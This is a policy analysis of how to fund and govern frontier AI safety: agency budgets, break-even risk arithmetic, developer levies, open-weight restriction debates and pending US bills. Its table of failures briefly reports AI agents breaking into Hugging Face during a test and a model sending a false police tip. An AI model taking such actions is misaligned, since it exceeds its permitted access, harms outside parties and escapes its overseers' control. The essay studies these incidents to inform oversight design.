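The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has a much larger budget than CAISI. BIS covers all controlled goods, from chips to weapons parts, and does not report separately what it spends on restricting AI models. The figures for its enforcement unit come from *FY27 BIS Budget* by Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau. ST&R's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* gives the budget request for the whole bureau, and Senate Appropriations Committee documents give its fiscal 2026 budget.

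| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $11 million | $28 million |
| BIS enforcement unit | $122 million, 299 posts | $301 million, 669 posts |
| BIS as a whole | $235 million | $450 million, 1,077 posts |

The requested increase for export enforcement alone is more than ten times the increase for CAISI. It would add twice as many posts in one year as the whole bureau gained from fiscal 2013 to 2024, when its funded posts rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office. A Senate bill would give the bureau $414.2 million, most of the requested amount, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

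Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Recent fines make this plausible. Kessler testified that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, well above the enforcement unit's budget. But a few cases account for most of the money, including a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment. Fine revenue also depends on the bureau catching violations, so it would fall to zero if enforcement deterred all of them.

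Companies can lose far more than the bureau spends. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The next month Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and $2.5 billion in sales that it could not deliver that quarter. Together, these are about 30 times the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026. If the chips would otherwise have trained Chinese frontier models, blocking the sales benefited American security, so not all of the loss was waste.

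Users would bear most of the losses from restricting open-weight models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Nagle and Yue found that closed models on a marketplace for language models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet handled about 80% of the traffic. They estimate that users worldwide could have saved a further $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and better than the closed ones they used.

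That figure measures savings that users could have made but didn't, so it is not the cost of a ban. A ban would remove those possible savings and the savings that users of open models already make. It might also let closed providers raise their prices. The estimate leaves out privacy and local control, which are hard to price, and any harm from misuse. It also covers open models of every size, while a rule aimed at the frontier would restrict only a few of them and leave many of the cheap ones available.

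### A break-even calculation

A programme that costs *C* a year and guards against a loss of *L* pays for itself, on average, if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by more than *C*/*L*. If the programme costs $100 million a year, as in the draft for CAISI, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, it breaks even by lowering the yearly probability by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 0.10% to 0.09%.

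| Yearly cost | Cut needed for a $100 billion loss | Cut needed for a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISI's present allocation) | 0.01 points | 0.001 points |
| $100 million | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $450 million (the BIS request) | 0.45 points | 0.045 points |
| $10 billion (assumed total cost of a broad restriction) | 10 points | 1 point |

How hard it is to achieve the small reductions in the right-hand column depends on the starting risk. A programme that must cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points to pay for itself has to prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes if that chance starts at 1%, and one in ten if it starts at 0.1%. If it starts below 0.01%, the programme cannot pay for itself even if it works perfectly. Without the starting risk, advocates of almost any safety programme can use these small numbers to make it seem a bargain.

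Nobody could check the result by waiting, either, because a catastrophe with a 0.10% yearly chance happens once in 1,000 years on average, and one with a 0.09% chance about once in 1,100. Adding up the benefits of several programmes can also count the same improvement more than once, for example if better security and better testing would each have stopped the same attack. A programme that passes the break-even test may still be a poor choice if another use of the same $100 million would prevent more harm.

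### What risk models can add

Engineers in other industries estimate the chance of rare disasters by breaking them into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study estimated the chance of a severe nuclear accident by assigning probabilities to failures of parts such as pumps and valves and calculating how those failures might combine.

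An analyst could treat a cyberattack that uses an AI model in the same way. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year are willing to attack a national payment system. Each has a 10% chance of getting the help it needs from a model, then a 5% chance of breaking in, and then a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of about 0.1%. Safeguards that halved the 10% would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $500 million a year.

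All four inputs are guesses. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the benefit of the safeguards could range from about $6 million to $40 billion at the extremes. The errors probably wouldn't all point the same way, though. If they are independent, a combined error of about a factor of nine (3 raised to the square root of 4) is more typical, which gives a range of $56 million to $4.5 billion. That range is still too wide to show whether a $100 million programme is worth its price.

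The model is more useful for comparing programmes that act on the same step. Suppose a $100 million programme would cut a group's chance of getting help from 10% to 5%, and a $30 million programme would cut it to 8%. The cheaper one removes a third more risk per dollar, whatever the other three numbers are. Separating the steps also helps identify what to measure next. AISI's count of how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is evidence about the 10% figure, and incident reports could improve the estimate of how many groups try.

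Jackson and colleagues discuss a more flexible version, the Bayesian network, in which each event's probability depends on earlier events and analysts can revise estimates as evidence arrives. They also explain why none of these methods transfers easily to frontier AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has listed. Existing methods for cybersecurity assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. Experts also struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for events they have never seen. The EU's code of practice requires developers to model such risks with "state of the art" methods without defining what those are.

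An agency that publishes a risk model at least has to state its assumptions, so others can challenge the weakest one. They can't do that with a break-even calculation that rests on a single unexplained percentage. But no current model can reliably distinguish a yearly risk of 0.01% from one of 1%.

### Taxes or fees

The usual arguments for public funding are that a catastrophe would mainly harm people outside the AI companies, that everyone can use test results, and that evaluators should be independent of the companies they judge. These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary company spending, but weaker reasons for taxpayers to bear the cost.

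If a developer spends too little on preventing harm to outsiders, the state can pay for prevention itself or make the developer pay, as it often does with pollution. Charging the developer has the advantage of making a risky product more expensive for the company that profits from it.

Shared results are a similarly limited argument for public funding. If Anthropic paid for a new test of biological risk, Google and Moonshot could benefit without contributing, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. A compulsory levy on all of them would solve this as well as a tax would. Everyone can use the results only if they are published. ABC News reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, which reduces what taxpayers get for their $10 million.

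An evaluator's independence depends on who can cut its funding or replace its staff. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors have contracts that restrict outside work, so AI developers can't become their customers. But public funding exposes evaluators to pressure from the government. In April the administration hired a director for the American centre and dismissed him within days. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator with a budget fixed by law for several years would be better protected from pressure by both the government and the companies it tests.

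Developers already make voluntary contributions. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI has also pledged £5.6 million to a research fund of more than £27 million run by Britain's AISI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Credits are useful and cost a developer less than their face value. But a donor can stop giving, and an institute that relies on gifts may hesitate to publish a result unwelcome to its donors.

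The largest developers could easily afford a levy. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. A charge of 0.1% on revenue above $500 million would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone, 80% of what IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI needs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but the levy would have added only about $17 million to it.

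Other regulators already charge the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget this way, and New York's amended RAISE Act lets the state charge large developers for the running costs of its new AI office. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons, although the agency disputed some of their data. A levy on AI developers should therefore not come with a promise of faster approval.

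If the government charged a fee for each test, developers would have a reason not to submit their models under the voluntary American framework. A charge on revenue would avoid this problem, but it would raise little from a company that gives its model weights away. A fixed fee for every training run above a certain size would apply to that company too, and a $1 million fee would add less than 1% to a development cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither the revenue charge nor the training fee would apply to a Chinese developer with no business in the United States.

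Taxes are the better source of funding for work that no company can reasonably be billed for, such as testing foreign open-weight models, supplying classified warnings to laboratories and collecting reports from hospitals that may never learn which model an attacker used. A levy seems fairer for testing a domestic developer's models and handling its incident reports, as long as the developer has no say in who does the work.

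## Fund capacity or restrict distribution: the arguments tested

Testing, laboratory security and incident reporting don't by themselves stop anyone from getting a published model. People who would fund these measures ahead of restricting distribution argue that restrictions mostly burden honest users, while determined attackers find another model. Supporters of restrictions reply that a single mistaken release is permanent, because nobody can take back published weights.

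### Watching the evidence

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, made an official case for building capacity in a report on open-weight models. The report's chapter *Policy Approaches* compares three options: restricting weights, monitoring models while building the ability to respond, and accepting and even promoting openness. NTIA recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and restrict a class of models if the evidence crossed them.

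The plan avoids imposing a restriction that may prove unnecessary. A ban in 2024 would have immediately taken access away from researchers and small companies to prevent harms that nobody had measured well. But waiting preserves the option to restrict only future models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the government can no longer restrict that model, so monitoring has to detect the danger before release.

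The capacity to monitor models also has to exist. NTIA named the cost to the government as a major drawback of monitoring and warned that, if done badly, it could use up public money without reducing the risks much. More than two years later, the main civilian testing centre has a budget of $15 million, which is too little to assess models systematically, according to the think tank Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. When officials restricted a model in June 2026, they sent one company a letter that gave no threshold. The government hardly tried monitoring, so this doesn't prove that it can't work. But it weakens the case for holding restriction in reserve, because officials who haven't decided what would trigger a restriction are likely to improvise one.

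Third Way calls the result "ad hoc governance", in which the White House decides on releases through executive orders and export directives. It wants mandatory vetting before release, by either the government's centre or independent organisations. Both versions depend on a properly funded centre, so even this proposal for more control requires funding capacity first.

### The industry letter

The companies that signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter favour openness more than NTIA did. The list has grown from 25 to more than 250 and now includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, though Anthropic is not on it.

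The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this, since its staff could investigate the break-in only with an open-weight model. Project Glasswing's repair record counts against it, because maintainers had too few people to check and fix the flaws that models had already found. Another free model would not have helped them much.

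Advocates of open models also argue that many outside researchers can find and correct faults in them, as programmers do with open-source software. The comparison holds only in part, because a programmer can read source code to find a fault, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still probe an open model's behaviour. They can also study its internals, which closed developers rarely allow.

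The signatories also warn, correctly, that thieves can breach closed models and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. The obvious remedy for breaches is better laboratory security, but the signatories request no money for it. The case for capacity would fund three instruments, and the only measure the signatories request that belongs to any of them is shared evaluation frameworks. They do not ask for government testers.

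The signatories defend distillation as widely used and legitimate, and would leave unlawful extraction to "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". That seems optimistic, because Anthropic already refused to sell access in China, yet it says laboratories there still collected more than 150 million exchanges through resellers.

Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. The letter appeared a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, when policymakers in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI, though it mentions neither China nor Moonshot. A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and security companies know what defenders need. But a chip maker gains from a release whether or not somebody later uses the model against a hospital, so its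 judgement about which restrictions are premature should carry less weight.

#### Paying for safer open models

Some advocates of openness want much more public money than any testing institute has requested. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open-weight models bring special safety problems, but opposes a ban because it would leave the world's users with Chinese models that may be more dangerous. He proposes that the government promise to pay American developers tens of billions of dollars for frontier open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety.

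At $20 billion, the programme would cost about 240 times what IFP thinks a fully equipped testing centre needs in a year. Its safety benefit depends on protections that survive hostile retraining. Filtering the training data has shown promise for biology, but nothing comparable exists for hacking. Without such protections, the government would pay for more capable models that anyone could misuse. The programme would be safer if it paid only after testers had retrained the model to cause harm and found it still below the danger threshold.

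The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a cheaper bargain. The leading laboratories would get the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. The schedule is the weak point, because customers who have planned around a release date will press the evaluators to meet it. The evaluators would need to be able to postpone a release without the laboratory losing its legal protection.

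### Resilience and the time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader argument against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that non-proliferation, or keeping a technology from spreading, requires cooperation from every country and company able to build it, and becomes harder as costs fall. It also concentrates the technology in a few hands, so one failure does more damage. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. For instance, email filters stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.

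Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheap and widespread later. She calls the interval an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to prepare.

For hacking, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of the buffer's length. Judging by the slow repairs under Glasswing, many defenders can't do enough in that time. Defences against biological threats can take even longer to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials won authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast. Governments would therefore have to start preparing before a dangerous ability appears, or find a way to lengthen the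 buffer.

Restricting distribution is one way to lengthen the buffer, which exists partly because the leading American laboratories keep their weights private. If they published each model as soon as they finished it, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. Toner's argument is therefore strong against trying to contain a capability permanently, but it gives some support to restricting distribution for a few months if that time is put to use.

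Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society slowly, over decades, because institutions take time to adopt it, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Criminals face fewer such obstacles. More than half of the AI-related attacks in the public tracker of hacking incidents date from 2026, although closer attention may explain some of the rise. The record supports the two researchers better on harm than on speed. The damage has stayed limited so far, and attackers have exploited hardly any of the published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic.

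Resilience also needs a different budget from what is usually proposed as capacity funding. Most of the protection comes from paying maintainers to write patches, helping hospitals install them and screening DNA orders. Evaluation and reporting can show where to spend the money, but doubling a government's testing budget would not necessarily make a hospital's network more secure.

### The case for restriction

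Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, defend non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare the most dangerous AI with weapons of mass destruction and argue that states should keep such AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

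The nuclear record shows that imperfect controls can achieve a great deal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Treaties and inspections are only part of the reason, since many countries never wanted the bomb and others relied on an ally's. The comparison fits the training of frontier models better than the distribution of their weights. Making material for a bomb takes large factories that inspectors can find, and training a frontier model similarly takes many thousands of chips, but anyone can copy weights from a public website without comparable facilities.

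#### The value of a short delay

The industry signatories themselves concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. That alone doesn't justify a ban, but it can justify waiting. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits of *b* a month, that a delay lasts *d* months and that it has a probability *p* of preventing a loss *L*. Ignoring discounting, the delay is worthwhile if

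*pL* > *bd*.

If the benefits are $500 million a month, a three-month delay costs $1.5 billion. The delay is worth that cost if it has more than a 1.5% chance of preventing a $100 billion loss, or more than a 0.15% chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look, because *p* is much smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. The model must be dangerous, reviewers must discover the danger in time, someone must act on what they find, and attackers must have no substitute that would do the same damage. If the probabilities are 5%, 50%, 50% and 40%, *p* is 0.5%. The delay would then be worthwhile against the trillion-dollar loss but not against the smaller one. All these figures are invented, and the two camps disagree most about the 40% chance that attackers have no substitute.

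#### More misusers

Supporters of restriction also argue that easy access leads to misuse by people who would never have stolen or built a model. The best evidence comes from image generators, since offenders made thousands of criminal images with tools they could run at home. Commey's results also support the argument for text models, because his ranking of release policies depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries.

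Opponents answer that people also misuse hosted models, and that few criminals own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, though they can rent access to one. Nobody has counted the people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, so neither side can quantify this effect.

A rule for frontier models would not apply to the image generators, which NTIA noted are far smaller than the models its report covered. The best-documented harm from open weights therefore supports action against particular tools and the sites that host them, but it is only indirect evidence for restricting the largest language models.

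#### One catastrophe against many benefits

In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health. To break even, a restriction that costs $10 billion a year needs to lower the yearly probability of a loss that size by only about 0.06 percentage points.

Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on how many models it covers. Suppose that open-weight models create a 0.2% yearly chance of such a pandemic, another invented figure. If an American rule removed only a fifth of that risk because most attackers could switch to foreign models, the reduction of 0.04 percentage points would not justify the cost. If China applied the same rule and together they removed half the risk, the reduction of 0.1 percentage points would justify it.

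Critics also object that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost anything, including the opposite policy. A restriction might cause a disaster by leaving defenders without the model that would have found a crucial flaw. Supporters can reply by narrowing the rule to models that tests show to be of real help in making a pandemic pathogen. That rule would cost far less than $10 billion, and it would apply where society is slow to recover and few defenders need the dangerous ability. The case is weaker for hacking, because substitutes arrive within months and defenders need the same skills as attackers. The narrow rule still requires a test that can identify which models qualify, and the trials with novices have so far given unclear results about laboratory work.

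### What each instrument needs from the others

Several failures of the past few years happened because one instrument was in place without another on which it depended.

| Instrument | What it depends on | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | Power to delay a release | British and American testers published results on Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but neither government could hold the weights back |
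| Pre-release evaluation | Containment | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| Incident reporting | Detection | Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that Claude had sent to the police |
| Incident reporting | Someone who acts on the warning | OpenAI's staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the run continue |
| Distribution control | A test that identifies dangerous models | The June 2026 order withdrew Fable over a jailbreak that, on Anthropic's evidence, added almost no risk |
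| Distribution control | Security of the weights | Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted it publicly about a week later |

In the example of the three-month delay, the four probabilities multiply, so the value of improving one depends on the others. Raising the reviewers' chance of finding the danger from 50% to 90% would lift *p* from 0.5% to 0.9%. But if nobody could act on the finding, *p* would be zero, and better tests would add nothing to the value of the delay. The next dollar is therefore often best spent on the most neglected of the four factors, which differs between countries. Britain, for example, has strong testers but no power over releases, whereas the European Union has that power but a small staff.

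The order in which governments build the instruments also matters. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence". The blueprint's severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and conditions for government purchasing all rely on methods that do not yet exist. A law imposing these duties immediately could produce a lot of paperwork that nobody knew how to judge.

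Other groups worry more about having evaluation methods without a legal duty to use them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations, told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would continue to fall short without binding federal standards. They want the government to set those standards and make independent evaluation compulsory. The two positions are compatible if Congress creates the legal duty now and adds detailed requirements as the methods improve. In the meantime, an emergency power could cover the clearest dangers.

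The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 is an example of control without published rules. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress sees this as formalising government approval for frontier releases. No statute required the approval, and the public had no criteria for judging whether the preview had been necessary or what justified ending it.

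### The bills before Congress

Three bills would replace this practice with law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | Control over release | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
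| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy |

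All of the bills combine evaluation with some power over distribution, so their sponsors have rejected a strict choice between the two. The FRONTIER Act is closest to the case for funding capacity. The MONITOR Act is a licensing scheme, which Hashim and colleagues describe as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act combines the most instruments. The announcement by Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and targeted emergency authority. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the breach of Hugging Face. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so testing could cover research models like the one behind that breach.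 The draft would also let the testing centre require limits on how fast a company's models gain capability.

Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. During those 18 months, the secretary could halt a model without standards for judging it. At the lag AISI measured for hacking, open-weight models could catch up with the best closed models of the day at least twice in that time.

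A bill's definitions can also leave gaps. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Based on details DeepSeek published, outsiders estimate that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of that threshold. V3 was the basis for R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models of its day. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check in advance, but an efficient developer can stay below it. Adding a test of what the model can do would close the gap but would require testing more models.

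The public debate over these bills focuses much more on testing and release than on the theft of weights. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a separate House bill would have GAO, Congress's auditor, examine how well companies protect their weights, and would require AI companies to give open-source developers access to models that can find and repair flaws. The audit would show Congress how serious the problem of weight security is, but would not fund better protection.

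None of this is close to becoming law. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Bipartisan support is also thin. Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and four other members from both parties, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. But Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

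### Capture and political misuse

A regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. Licensing gives large developers an advantage even if officials are honest. If approval cost $20 million per model, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $100 million. Developers of closed models could also gain from a rule that removed free competitors. Exempting small models only reduces the problem, because a new company must eventually pass the threshold to compete.

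Programmes that build capacity can be captured as well. Companies that hope to sell open models to the government would try to shape the criteria for Hedlin's payments, and evaluators may go easy on developers who control their access. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers instead of only funding the government's centre. The necessary tests do not exist yet, and a market for verification would draw money and talent into inventing them. It would also free small evaluators such as METR and Apollo from negotiating for access. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers will compete partly by being agreeable.

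An experiment in India suggests how to prevent this. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions. Repeat checks would be harder in AI because a model's capabilities are much harder to measure than smoke. Random assignment and central payment would be simple to copy, but because there are only a few qualified evaluators, they would soon be assigned to the same developers again.

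Political misuse is the greater worry with restriction. All three bills would place the new regulator in the department whose secretary shut down Fable in June with a letter that gave no reasons, while models with comparable abilities reportedly faced no such order. Sara Jacobs's office promises due process in the SAFE AI Act. For that promise to mean much, an emergency order would need written reasons, a finding from the testers, an early expiry date and a quick appeal to a court. Supporters of strong powers can fairly answer that a court may be too slow when a model is already attacking other computers. An order that takes effect at once and lapses after two weeks unless a judge extends it would largely address that concern.

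Officials can misuse testing and reporting too. The White House briefly cut off British testers' access to new American models, and an administration could leak one company's incident reports while keeping another's confidential. Applying the same tests and reporting rules to every developer above a threshold would make favouritism harder.

Independent state laws are a further protection, because they keep a captured or partisan federal agency from being the only authority. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) rated the Great American AI Act, the long draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, as the best federal framework proposed by July. He still judged it harmful on balance as written, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Developers would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and they are right that complying with fifty would cost more, but the three states with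 frontier AI laws already share most of their definitions.
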